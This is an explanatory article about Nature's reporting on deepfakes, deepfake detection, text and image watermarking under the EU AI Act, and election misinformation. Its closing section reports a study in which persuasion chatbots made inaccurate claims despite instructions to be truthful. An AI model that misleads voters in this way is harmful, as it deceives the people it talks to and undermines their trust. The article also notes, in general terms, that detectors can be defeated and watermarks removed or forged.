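# Nature's coverage of deepfakes and AI-generated misinformation

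## The 2023 feature on stopping deepfakes

*Nature* is a weekly science journal that publishes research papers and runs its own newsroom. Since 2023, its journalists, editors and contributing scientists have all dealt with fakery by generative AI, meaning AI systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request. Much of the coverage concerns deepfakes, which are images, videos or audio recordings that AI has made or altered so that they seem to show something real.

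Video deepfakes differ in how much of a person the software replaces. In *Creating, Using, Misusing, and Detecting Deep Fakes*, the forensics researcher Hany Farid (2022) describes the main types. A lip-sync fake changes only the mouth, to fit a new soundtrack. A face swap puts one person's face, from eyebrows to chin, on another person's head. In a puppet-master fake, one person's expressions and head movements drive a synthetic version of someone else's whole head. Many fake still faces come from a generative adversarial network, a pair of programs that train against each other. The generator starts from random pixels and produces a face, which the discriminator compares with a store of real faces. The generator then adjusts its output until the discriminator can no longer distinguish it from the real ones. A fake made this way has therefore already passed one detector (software that assesses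 from the content alone whether AI made or altered it) before anyone sees it.

Articles in *Nature* vary a good deal in authority. Journalists write the news features from interviews and published work, without peer review. Editorials are unsigned and give the journal's opinion. Comment articles give the opinions of outside experts, often at the editors' invitation; the publisher's help page, *What submissions does Nature Portfolio Journals accept?*, says that many sections of *Nature* take no unsolicited pieces. Only research papers go to independent specialists, who check the methods and evidence before acceptance. A scientist's remark in a feature therefore carries only that scientist's authority. The news team is editorially independent of the publisher, Springer Nature, whose *Editorial policies* forbid commercial and executive staff to interfere in editorial decisions. Springer Nature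 also owns many sister journals, such as *Scientific Reports*, whose papers are not *Nature* papers.

### Jones's four defences

In September 2023 *Nature* ran "How to stop AI deepfakes from sinking society — and science", a news feature by the science journalist Nicola Jones. This account is based on Jones's blog post *Deepfaked* (2023) and on short notices from two universities whose researchers she quoted, Lancaster University (*How can we "stop deepfakes from sinking society?"*) and the University at Buffalo (*How to stop AI deepfakes from sinking society*, 2023).

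Jones names provenance tracking, detection, legislation and education as defences against misuse. Provenance tracking gives a file a signed record of its origin and edits. Lancaster's notice also mentions watermarks, which are hidden patterns that matching software can find later. Both methods require the maker of the camera or generator to cooperate. Detection is for files that have neither a signed record nor a watermark. Legislation is meant to hold someone responsible for the harm, and education is meant to prepare viewers.

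According to Lancaster University, Wil Corvey of DARPA, the US military's research agency, thinks that why somebody made an image matters more than how much of it is synthetic. This is sensible, since plenty of harmless pictures now involve AI and an old, genuine photograph can deceive if it has a false caption. Intent is a good thing for readers to ask about, but very hard to assess automatically. The University at Buffalo lists the intent behind a fake, along with who made it, among the things that researchers still struggle to establish.

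Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, worried that generative technology had arrived too suddenly for people to get any practice with it or build up scepticism. Sophie Nightingale, a psychologist at Lancaster, worried that people were losing the ability to know where to place their trust, which she called "a real problem for democracy". A campaign that teaches everyone to doubt what they see would help with the first problem but could easily worsen the second.

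On her blog, Jones described herself as "more intrigued than scared", although the feature's title suggests an emergency. Editors usually write the headlines, which may explain some of the difference. She wrote that most of the real damage extends things people already did without the technology, such as faking pictures of war, and she expected the four defences to be "reasonably effective". Her own trials of the tools probably didn't alarm her much. An image generator did badly when she asked it for a penguin fighting a monster for her son's storybook. A voice-cloning service needed ten minutes of her speech, and although her children thought the result sounded just like her, the free version said "gibber" whenever it reached a word outside its small vocabulary.

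Forgery has become much easier since then. Siwei Lyu (2026), in *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025*, reports that a few seconds of audio are now enough to make a convincing voice clone, and cites an estimate by the security firm DeepStrike that the number of deepfakes online rose from roughly 500,000 in 2023 to about 8 million in 2025. This doesn't refute Jones's point that the harms are old ones, but it does mean that far more people can commit telephone fraud, far more often. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review from May 2025, supports some of her calm. It found 22 relevant studies amid a large literature of grave warnings, which seldom came with evidence.

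### The blink test

Lyu, a computer scientist now at Buffalo, was also one of the researchers in Jones's feature. Buffalo highlights the feature's example of blinking, which is a good illustration of how a detector works and how it stops working.

In their 2018 paper *In Ictu Oculi*, Li, Chang and Lyu noted that people in face-swapped videos hardly blinked. A resting adult blinks about 17 times a minute, and each blink lasts 0.1 to 0.4 seconds. They estimated that a photograph with an exposure of 1/30 of a second has about a 7.5% chance of catching a blink, and people rarely post pictures with their eyes shut. A network that learns a face from such photographs gets almost no examples of closed eyelids, so it never learns to generate them.

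Their detector first found the face in each frame and located landmarks on it, such as the corners of the eyes. It then rotated and scaled the face so that the eyes were always level and in the same place, and cut out the region around each eye. One neural network reduced each cut-out to a set of visual features. A second network, with a memory that carried over from frame to frame, estimated whether the eye was open or closed. The memory helps because a small or half-shut eye is ambiguous in a single frame, but an eye that has just blinked will very likely stay open for the next few frames. Going too long without a blink counted as evidence that the face was fake.

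On a scale where 1 is perfect, the system scored 0.99, a network without the memory scored 0.98, and a simple ratio of the eye's height to its width scored 0.79, so the memory added very little. These scores measure how well the software told open eyes from closed ones in a test set of ten videos, which is easier than detecting deepfakes. Lyu's *Detecting deepfake videos in the blink of an eye* reports a deepfake detection rate of over 95%.

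The same article explained how to beat the test by adding pictures of closed eyes to the training data or by training on video. The clue had come from a gap in the training data, and nothing in the technique stopped anyone from filling it. Forgers did this or something similar, and after the 2018 paper deepfakes began to blink more normally. Lyu told the telecoms company Verizon, in *Media Forensics*, that "people very quickly take note and develop counteracting methods". By the time of Jones's feature, generators no longer had the problem.

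Researchers moved on to other clues, and Lyu's group built the DeepFake-o-meter, which examines a file in several ways. Deepfake detection made *Nature*'s list for 2024, according to the University at Buffalo's *Seven technologies to watch in 2024* (2024). But by January 2026, Lyu no longer considered flicker and warping around the eyes and jaw useful clues. Newer video models handle a person's identity separately from the motion and keep both steady from frame to frame, so these flaws have disappeared too. Lyu now expects the useful defences to be signed provenance records and forensic software, with visual inspection helping little.

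### People against detectors

Psychologists have measured how well people can still spot fakes by eye. *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Natalie Ebner's group at the University of Florida, compared people with software on the same material. In the first experiment, 2,203 undergraduates each rated 200 faces, half real and half generated by StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network from 2020. In the second, 1,901 undergraduates watched 70 ten-second videos of a person talking, 35 of them fakes from a 2020 research collection. The team ran two detectors on the faces and two others on the videos.

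| | Genuine items judged genuine | Fakes judged fake | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces: people | 67% | 31% | 49% |
| Faces: better detector | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Videos: people | 75% | 50% | 63% |
| Videos: better detector | 14% | 83% | 49% |

The weaker detectors scored 79% on faces and 39% on videos. Science News summarised the overall results in its headline, *AI models spot deepfake images, but people catch fake videos*, but the separate results for real and fake items are more interesting. People called about two-thirds of faces real, whether or not they were. They did no better than chance on fake videos, and their advantage over the detectors came from recognising genuine footage. The better video detector flagged 83% of the fakes and 86% of the genuine clips as fake, so its verdict didn't help to tell them apart.

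Some of the contrast comes from the choice of material. The image detectors looked for traces left by adversarial networks, and such a network had generated the fakes. The task was harder for people because the researchers had removed fake faces with visible flaws. For the videos, they excluded any detector trained on the same collection, to test how well existing tools handle unfamiliar fakes. The tools performed poorly, which is probably the paper's most useful result, since a detector in daily use constantly encounters unfamiliar fakes. The human lead on video is less secure. The clips were old-fashioned face swaps, and Lyu judges that current fakes reliably fool non-experts on low-resolution video calls and social media. A September 2026 review, *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, likewise concludes that synthetic content becomes harder for people to spot as visible anomalies disappear,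 and finds no single way of looking that separates all the fake faces from the real ones.

Even 97% is less than it sounds. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 photographs on a website are fake. A detector that is right 97% of the time on both kinds will catch 97 of them, and it will also flag 297 of the 9,900 genuine ones, so that three alarms in four are false positives. Farid, interviewed in Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*, calls keeping this number low the hardest part of the job, because people ignore a detector that cries wolf as they ignore car alarms. Farid is more hopeful about live video calls than about files. A forger on a call has to produce the fake in real time, while the software can wait five seconds and examine hundreds of frames. (Farid's company sells such software.)

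### Scientists as targets

In 2024 *Nature* followed Jones's feature, whose title ends with "and science", with an article about researchers whose faces appear in fake videos. beSpacific's blog post *Scientists are falling victim to deepfake AI video scams* includes a long extract and credits it to *Nature*; the date is inferred from a reference to that year's US presidential election. One victim, Mohan, appears in a video promising that people could live to 100 if they take a certain herbal product. He feared damage to his reputation and legal action from bodies such as India's medical association. Christopher Doss of the RAND Corporation, a US policy research organisation, told *Nature* that scientists make good targets because anyone spreading misinformation (false or misleading content, whatever the intent) wants to use a source that people trust. He expected more such cases.

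Whitehead (2025) describes a later deepfake, a Facebook advertisement in which the endocrinologist Jonathan Shaw seemed to call doctors "idiots" for prescribing metformin, a standard diabetes drug. eWeek's *AI Deepfakes of Real Doctors Flood Social Media With Health Misinformation* (December 2025) reported on an investigation by the fact-checkers Full Fact into doctored videos of real physicians selling supplements.

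*Nature*'s article relied on an experiment that Doss had published the year before in *Scientific Reports*. Doss, Mondschein and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfakes and scientific knowledge dissemination*, recruited 3,035 people: US adults, teachers and school principals, pupils aged about 12, and 87 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Each participant watched four clips about climate change, each 10 to 15 seconds long and with a different speaker. Two of the speakers, including the activist Greta Thunberg, warn about climate change, and two, including the retired physicist Richard Lindzen, are sceptics. For each speaker, participants were randomly shown either the genuine clip or a deepfake in which the same person argued the opposite.

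*Nature* reported that between 27% and 50% of respondents could not identify the fakes, but in the paper that range covers genuine and fake clips together and counts "cannot tell" as a failure. On the fakes alone, the share of wrong or undecided answers ran from 20% among the Carnegie Mellon students to 54% among adults, which is above *Nature*'s upper figure. Adults did especially badly with the Lindzen clips, and were 39 percentage points less likely to judge the fake correctly than the genuine one. The team made these modest forgeries by animating a still picture of the speaker with another person's movements and keeping that person's voice.

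The results for education, the fourth of Jones's defences, are mixed. Viewers who said they had relied on knowing the speaker's opinions were 38 to 48 points more likely to recognise a genuine clip, but this is a correlation, and it was smaller and less consistent for fakes. Teachers, principals and both groups of students got worse by the third and fourth clips, which is evidence against training people simply by showing them many deepfakes.

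### Laws and warnings

Farid worked on early drafts of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 US law against sharing intimate images without consent, and now calls the result "a terrible law". In the Scientific American interview, Farid complains that the law gives platforms 48 hours to remove an image when most of the harm happens in the first minutes, sets no penalty for false reports, and does not target the makers of "nudifying" apps. Farid would rather target the app stores, web hosts and payment companies that make such apps profitable.

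European law relies more on disclosure. The EU's AI Act requires people who make deepfakes with AI to disclose it, on the assumption that viewers will then discount them. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested that assumption in three experiments with a total of 673 people. In the second, participants watched an invented local official admit on hidden camera to taking a bribe, then rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). Those who saw the deepfake without a warning averaged 2.14, while those who first read that this particular video was a deepfake averaged 0.62. A control group, for whom slot-machine noise drowned out the confession, averaged −0.29. The warning therefore removed roughly three fifths of the deepfake's effect. Across the experiments, the influence persisted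 even among people who said they knew the video was fake.

Clark and Lewandowsky concede that some participants may have judged the official's guilt only within the story. If the result holds, it goes further than Jones's remark that plenty of people will believe whatever they want to, because nobody had any reason to want a fictional official to be guilty. Warnings also had the kind of drawback that Nightingale feared. When participants read only a general reminder that deepfakes exist before watching the genuine video, their average rating of the official's guilt fell from 2.18 to 1.49.

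## Invisible marks on AI-generated text and images

Detectors depend on traces that a generator leaves by accident, and those traces can disappear, as happened with blinking. A company that runs a generator can instead add a trace deliberately and keep the means of detecting it. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was already doing this to text from the Gemini chatbot when *Nature* published its method in October 2024. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, called SynthID-Text. The paper was peer-reviewed, but the product's makers did the testing.

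### How the text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "The weather today was cold and", after which "overcast" and "grey" are both likely and the reader rarely cares which one appears. SynthID-Text changes only how the software draws the token, not the model or its probabilities.

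The software combines a secret key with the last four tokens of the text to produce a seed, a number that looks random but is always the same for the same key and four tokens. It uses the seed to give each candidate token a score of 0 or 1, with equal chance, for each round of a knockout tournament. It then draws candidates at random according to the model's probabilities, so a likely token may enter several times. Three rounds need eight candidates. The software pairs them and keeps the one with the higher first-round score from each pair, breaking ties at random. It pairs the winners again and compares their second-round scores, and the winner of the final round becomes the next token.

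Anyone who has the key can check a text without running the model. The detector works out the seed at each position from the four preceding tokens, looks up the scores of the token at that position, and averages the scores over the whole text. When a person writes without the key, high and low scores are equally common, so the average is near one half. The average is higher in marked text because high-scoring tokens won the matches.

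In a tournament with one round and two candidates, if the candidates are different tokens, both score 0 only a quarter of the time, so the winner averages 0.75. If they are the same token, they have the same score, so the winner averages 0.5. If the candidates differ half the time, the marked text averages 0.625.

The average for unmarked text varies around 0.5 by chance. Over T tokens, its standard deviation (the usual size of a chance deviation) is 0.5/√T, or about 0.035 for 200 tokens. At that length, an average of 0.625 is about 3.5 standard deviations above chance, and only about one unmarked text in 4,000 would score as high. Over 20 tokens, the standard deviation is 0.11, so the same average is only 1.1 standard deviations above chance, and about one unmarked text in eight would score as high. The last column below gives the share of marked texts that the one-round detector would catch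 with its threshold set to flag at most 1% of unmarked ones.

| Length | How often the candidates differ | Average score | Standard deviations above chance | Marked texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | half the time | 0.625 | 3.5 | 89% |
| 20 tokens | half the time | 0.625 | 1.1 | 8% |
| 200 tokens | one time in ten | 0.525 | 0.7 | 5% |
| 5,000 tokens | one time in ten | 0.525 | 3.5 | 89% |

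Predictable text is as hard to mark as short text. In Anthropic's example, a sentence about Isaac Newton's *Principia*, the next word has to be "Mathematica". Both candidates will be "Mathematica" nearly every time, and the tournament then has no effect.

The real system normally uses 30 rounds, so every token supplies 30 scores instead of one. Running all the rounds literally would require drawing about a billion candidates per token, so the software calculates with the probabilities directly. Later rounds add less and less because each round reduces the variety among the surviving candidates. Dathathri and colleagues also note that larger and more advanced models tend to concentrate probability on fewer possible next tokens. They measured detection on small models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, so the mark may well be fainter per word in the far stronger models of 2026.

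### Does the mark change the writing?

When each match has two candidates, the watermark doesn't change a word's overall probability, averaged over all possible seeds. Suppose the model gives "overcast" probability p. Both candidates are "overcast" with probability p², in which case it wins automatically. Exactly one is "overcast" with probability 2p(1 − p), and it wins half of those matches on average across seeds. Its total probability of winning is therefore p² + p(1 − p) = p.

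This holds for a single token, but in a long answer the same four tokens can come up more than once. They then produce the same seed, and the text can fall into repetitive loops. SynthID-Text therefore skips the tournament whenever it has already used those four tokens as context in the same answer. A stronger setting, with more than two candidates per match, makes the mark easier to find but distorts the text.

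Dathathri and colleagues tested the effect of watermarking on users by sending a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one. Over nearly 20 million responses, the rate of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01% and the rate of thumbs-down ratings by 0.02%. Both differences favoured the watermarked model but were well within chance. Presumably most users never clicked either thumb, so the number of ratings must be a good deal smaller than 20 million. In a more controlled test, raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions and found no significant difference in grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. Watermarking added 0.57% to the time per token on one of the small models.

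Neither test would reveal a loss of variety between answers, since users mostly see one answer at a time. The paper reports some loss of variety at the setting Gemini uses.

The team tested detection on the models' answers to questions that call for a few sentences of explanation, and set the threshold so that 1% of human-written answers would be wrongly flagged. At equal length, SynthID-Text found more of the marked answers than Gumbel sampling, an earlier method that also preserves the odds of each word. The advantage was larger when the model's choices were more predictable. In its stronger setting, and for the same loss of quality, SynthID-Text also did substantially better on 200-token texts than Soft Red List, a method that raises the odds of some words. The team could hold detection at 95% and false positives at 1% if the software returned no verdict on uncertain cases. That seems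 a sensible option for teachers and editors, since an uncertain result is easier for them to accept than a false accusation.

### Must a watermark be watertight?

*Nature* ran an editorial on the subject the same week, *AI watermarking must be watertight to be effective* (2024). The editors wrote in its summary that scientists were closing in on a reliable tool that would not spoil the user's experience, but that robustness remained a challenge.

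Dathathri and colleagues list the removal and forgery of marks as open problems, and concede that edits to the text weaken a mark. Pang (2024), also writing that week, reported that common design choices left text watermarks surprisingly open to both removal and forgery, and that fixing one problem caused drawbacks elsewhere. An outside expert who commented on the *Nature* paper for Science Media Centre Spain welcomed the technique but expected later changes to the text to limit its use. These problems remained unsolved in May 2026, when a European Commission (2026) study on marking text still counted forgery among the risks and discussed how hard it was to meet every legal requirement in full.

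How robust a watermark must be depends on its use. Removing a mark gains someone nothing they couldn't get by using an unmarked model, and many of those exist because nobody can force a watermark on open models that people run on their own machines. A great deal of AI text comes from people who paste it without thinking about watermarks, and even a fragile mark will catch much of that. A search engine could use such a signal to rank pages. A university that wants to discipline a student needs a much stronger one, and forgery is the greater worry there because a forged mark implicates an innocent person.

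### What European law requires

Marking AI-generated content was voluntary for companies in 2024, but it has been a legal duty in the EU since 2 August 2026, under Article 50 of the AI Act. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* sets out separate duties for providers, the companies that develop AI systems, and deployers, the people and organisations that use them professionally. Providers must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can recognise them. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Deployers must visibly label deepfakes, as well as AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. A provider's hidden mark does not fulfil the deployer's duty, because viewers must be able to notice the label without special tools. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide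 turnover.

The Act's exemptions are wide. Providers do not have to mark source code, or text that the system has only edited in standard ways, such as by correcting grammar. Deployers do not have to label AI-written text if someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it and either a competent person has reviewed its substance or an editor has exercised real control over it. The Act also does not cover a private individual who makes a deepfake and posts it on social media with no professional purpose, which excludes many of the fakes that people worry about.

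The Act requires marks to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable (usable across different companies' systems) as far as technically feasible. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) had warned that many such mandates assume more than current systems can deliver, and that watermarking might become a symbolic substitute for tougher regulation. The "technically feasible" clause addresses the first concern by lowering the requirement, but it leaves unclear how much a provider must achieve.

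The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, supplies much of the detail. According to the Commission, six independent experts led the drafting, with more than 187 participants. Two law firms have reviewed the code, Freshfields in *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) and Orrick in *EU AI Act* (2026). Most content needs both a hidden watermark and signed metadata. Plain text, such as an answer in a chat window, cannot carry metadata and needs only the watermark, and text under 200 tokens needs no mark. That threshold is consistent with the one-round example, where the detector caught 89% of marked texts at 200 tokens and 8% at 20.

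A watermark detector recognises only marks made with its own key, so a fact-checker with a suspicious text would have to try one company's tool after another. To avoid this, the code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, for instance through a shared service or a readable label in the content that identifies the right tool.

By 18 November 2026, the European Commission listed 266 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Search Engine Journal reported that in August Google was marking text from the Gemini app, while OpenAI had marks for supported images and audio but did not list text as a supported format.

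### Signed records for images

The other mark the code asks for is a signed provenance record, or provenance metadata. The code names no technology, but IPTC, a standards body for the news media, says only C2PA meets the code's criteria. C2PA is an open standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Camera makers and photo-editing programs also use it.

When Claude produces an image in a supported format, Anthropic attaches a short, cryptographically signed note to the file stating that Claude made or processed it. The issuer signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody changes the signed information, the check fails.

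A watermark is part of the content, whereas this record is stored alongside it and leaves the picture unchanged. The record can hold more information, such as a history of edits, and any C2PA tool can read it and get a definite answer. Detecting a watermark requires the right key and yields only a probability. However, a text watermark survives copying and pasting, while a record can get lost in the ordinary handling of a file, so the code calls for both where possible. A missing record proves little, because many genuine photographs never had one. A valid record can show which camera took a picture, but not whether the scene was staged.

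### Claude's watermark and its critics

Anthropic announced its invisible marks in August 2026. Its text watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, so two competing companies now use a method from a *Nature* paper. On 13 August *Nature* covered the announcement in *Can Anthropic’s invisible watermarks curb ‘AI slop’?* (2026), where “slop” means mass-produced, low-quality AI content. According to the headline, researchers remained sceptical.

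A hidden mark can reduce slop only if websites check for it and act on the result, and few can do so yet. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, 19 Claude models could carry the text watermark by early December, though six of the older ones could not do so reliably under all settings. Anyone could check a file's signed record for free, but watermark detection was still in private preview. It was open to approved organisations such as regulators, fact-checkers, educational bodies and independent researchers, and to some businesses with their own legal duties. The code allows such limits for plain text while detection remains less reliable, but they leave ordinary readers unable to check a suspicious article for a watermark.

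Many users complained instead that the mark would identify their own work as AI-generated. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, objected that Claude would mark text it had only proofread, which the Act exempts, while a publisher could run an article written entirely by AI without a label. A publisher can omit the visible label if somebody has properly reviewed the article, but the hidden watermark would still be in it.

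Anthropic replied the next day that, in proofreading, the watermark affects only the words that Claude chooses. This is because when a model copies a sentence, each next word is almost fully determined, so the candidates are nearly always identical and the scores stay close to chance. Correcting a few commas will seldom leave a detectable mark, but heavier editing can, and Anthropic concedes that its detector cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited.

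404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* objects to watermarking because no good writer regards two words as interchangeable. That is a fair description of good writers, but the software already chose at random between words like "overcast" and "grey" before watermarking, so the complaint is about how language models write.

Others worry about what readers will infer from a mark. CREATe, a copyright research centre, reports that fiction writers fear for their reputations, but it attributes the conclusions people draw from a watermark more to social norms than to any fault of Anthropic's. Monash Lens, Monash University's magazine, agrees with the users that a mark cannot show how somebody used AI or whether they deserve blame. It also gives the plainest argument for marks, that anything making low-effort AI content harder to get away with is welcome.

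The better argument for marking may be that the alternative, detectors that judge text by its style, performs inconsistently. Dathathri and colleagues cite evidence that these detectors can wrongly flag non-native speakers more often. A watermark detector looks for agreement with a secret key, so a stiff or unusual style shouldn't count against anyone. However, a student who writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it into English will hand in a fully marked text, because Claude chose every English word and the Commission's guidelines do not treat translation as exempt editing. The detector would give the same result as for an essay Claude had written from scratch, even though the ideas and argument were entirely the student's.

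## Elections and the persuasion of voters

Dozens of countries held national elections in 2024, providing an early test of the 2023 feature's concern for democracy. At the end of January, the *Nature* feature *Deepfakes, trolls and cybertroopers* (2024) examined how social media might sway those elections. It begins in Indonesia, two weeks before a general election, with "buzzers", people who earn money by posting large amounts of material on social media. Ika Idris, a social scientist at Monash University's Jakarta campus, was tracking hate speech and the influence of misinformation on voters. One example of the misinformation was a deepfake video of a presidential candidate speaking Chinese, which would suggest a close alliance with China.

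Measuring the effect of such a video is much harder than finding it. Idris would need to know who saw it, what else they saw, and how they would have voted if they hadn't seen it. Social media companies hold much of that information, and researchers were struggling to get it. Kate Starbird, who studies online rumours at the University of Washington, told *Nature* that researchers had to learn to work with more limited data, and that some were developing new ways to analyse videos.

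### A dispute over harm

In June 2024 *Nature* published two pieces that seemed to disagree about how much misinformation matters. *Misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than you might think*, a comment article by Ecker, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2024), responded to critics who considered the danger exaggerated or the word "misinformation" too subjective to be useful. As evidence, it cited false beliefs that remain common although the facts are beyond reasonable doubt, such as the belief that widespread fraud marred the 2020 US presidential election. Lewandowsky, one of the co-authors, later tested warnings on deepfakes.

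In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on what people see online. They concluded that average exposure to false and inflammatory content is low, and that most of it is among a small fringe who look for it. They also thought that commentators blame recommendation algorithms and social media for too much, including political polarisation.

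These positions conflict less than the titles suggest. Serious harm can occur even when the average is low. It took only a few thousand people who believed in a stolen election to storm the US Capitol in January 2021. Budak and colleagues themselves wanted to hold platforms accountable for exposure among the heaviest consumers of false content, where they saw the greatest risk. They also warned that harms may be worse outside the United States and western Europe, where there is little research.

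Neither piece was mainly about AI. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made the sceptical case on AI in 2023, which the civil-society alliance CIVICUS summarises in *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*. They argued that AI makes false content cheaper to produce, but that the small number of people willing to believe such content had always limited its spread more than the supply had. They also argued that more realistic fakes would have little extra effect, because people accept what fits their existing views, and that advertisers could already tailor messages to individuals without AI.

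### Counting election deepfakes

After the elections, CIVICUS wrote of the three sceptics, "They were right." It relied largely on a count by the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body that found 215 incidents across the 50 countries with competitive national elections in 2024. That is about four per country, though India and the United States had 30 each and a fifth of the countries had none. CIVICUS calls all 215 disinformation (false content spread to deceive), but this can't be right, because its own breakdown classes 38% of the incidents involving national parties and candidates as beneficial.

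Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 cases from *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They counted a case as deceptive if someone had used AI to make viewers believe something false, such as that a candidate had said words he never said. They counted parody, openly acknowledged AI use and wrong answers from chatbots as non-deceptive. Half the cases, 39, showed no deceptive intent. In one of these, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters.

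Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of replicating each of the 39 deceptive cases without AI, and it was never more than a few hundred dollars. In their best-known example, a robocall used a clone of President Biden's voice to ask people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. A voice impersonator could have recorded it. One video in the database turned out to feature a hired actor and no AI. Kapoor and Narayanan also cite the News Literacy Project, which found "cheap fakes", made with ordinary editing or false captions, seven times as often as AI content in the 2024 US election.

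This is good evidence against the prediction that deepfakes would swamp the 2024 elections. It is much weaker evidence about their effects, because a count of deepfakes doesn't measure how many people watched or believed each one. Such collections also include only the fakes that somebody noticed. CIVICUS reports that countries with few or no cases tended to have less press coverage and internet use, and fakes that circulated in private messages presumably went unrecorded nearly everywhere. Investigators could not identify the original source in 46% of the 215 incidents. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their database may have many gaps, although a similar list by the German Marshall Fund, covering a few more months, had only 133 entries.

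The division into deceptive and harmless uses also leaves out much propaganda. In the Indonesian election that Idris was studying, AI-generated cartoons made the eventual winner, Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, look likeable. Nobody mistook the cartoons for photographs. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) reports that political consultants and influencers often prefer obvious or flattering uses because these carry less legal and reputational risk. A search for deceptive fakes would miss most of that work.

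Some of the harm may come from false claims that real recordings are deepfakes. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), the legal scholar Nathaniel Persily worries more about dishonest politicians making such claims than about people falling for fakes. These databases would not include such claims, because no deepfake is involved. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor adds that people may dislike a politician more after seeing an ad they know is synthetic. Clark and Lewandowsky found something similar with their fictional official.

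### Chatbots that argue for a candidate

In December 2025 *Nature* published *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI that argues with voters rather than faking content. The researchers ran experiments before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, with 2,306 participants in the United States, 1,530 in Canada and 2,118 in Poland.

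American participants first rated their preference on a scale from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump). The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that argued for either Harris or Trump. They told the chatbot to focus on either policy or personality, and to be respectful, stick to facts and adapt its case to the participant's stated views. After three rounds of messages, which took about six minutes, participants rated their preference again. Because assignment was random, any consistent difference between the groups afterwards must come from the conversations, a causal link that counts of deepfakes could not establish.

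The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 2.3 points towards Trump. (Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reverses these two groups.) People who already supported the chatbot's candidate moved much less.

*Nature*'s own news report on the paper said that preferences had swung by up to 15 percentage points. None of the main averages for a candidate is that high:

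| Experiment | Group | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Likely Trump voters | Preference, 0–100 | 3.9 points towards Harris |
| United States | Likely Harris voters | Preference, 0–100 | 2.3 points towards Trump |
| Canada and Poland | Opponents of the chatbot's candidate | Preference, 0–100 | About 10 points towards that candidate |
| United States | All participants | Would vote for the candidate today | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 percentage points |
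| Canada | All participants | Would vote for the candidate today | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 percentage points |
| Poland | All participants | Would vote for the candidate today | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 percentage points |
| Massachusetts | Voters on a ballot question | Support for legalising psychedelics, 0–100 | 10 points or more |

The 15-point figure is a maximum, so it probably describes a particular subgroup or the Massachusetts question, on which most people presumably had weaker opinions than they had about Trump. "Percentage points" is also a misleading unit for the preference scale, because someone can move 15 points, from 10 to 25, and still firmly support the same candidate.

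The figures for votes bear more directly on elections, but each combines two effects because it compares people who heard the case for a candidate with people who heard the case for the rival. From before the conversation to after it, the pro-Harris chatbot raised the share who would vote for Harris by 2.1 percentage points, and the pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump's share by 1.4. Lin and colleagues planned the analysis of preferences in advance but added this analysis of the US votes after the fact. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), the commentary that *Nature* published with the paper, puts the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

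The chatbots also had a small effect on turnout. Among both Trump and Harris supporters, those who talked to a chatbot that favoured their own candidate rated themselves about 2 points more likely to vote, on a scale of 100, than those who talked to the opposing chatbot. Ratings had little room to rise, since the typical participant had already answered 100. In Canada, the chatbots had no significant overall effect on turnout.

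When the researchers contacted the American participants a month later, roughly a third of the shift in preference remained. That is smaller than the headline figures, but still quite large for a six-minute conversation. A campaign could also hold its conversations in the last week before the vote, leaving less time for the effect to fade.

### Facts, and false ones

Vargiu and Nai report that, of 27 rhetorical strategies the chatbots used, supplying facts was among the best predictors of success. In Canada, the researchers also tested a version that had to avoid facts and evidence. The share of participants who would vote for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, rose by 7.2 percentage points during conversations with facts and by 2.5 points during those without. But removing the facts made no significant difference to stated votes for Mark Carney or either Polish candidate.

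The researchers rated thousands of the chatbots' statements for accuracy. Most were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, despite instructions to be truthful. David Rand, a senior author, said in a statement carried by The Good Men Project that even accurate claims can mislead by leaving things out.

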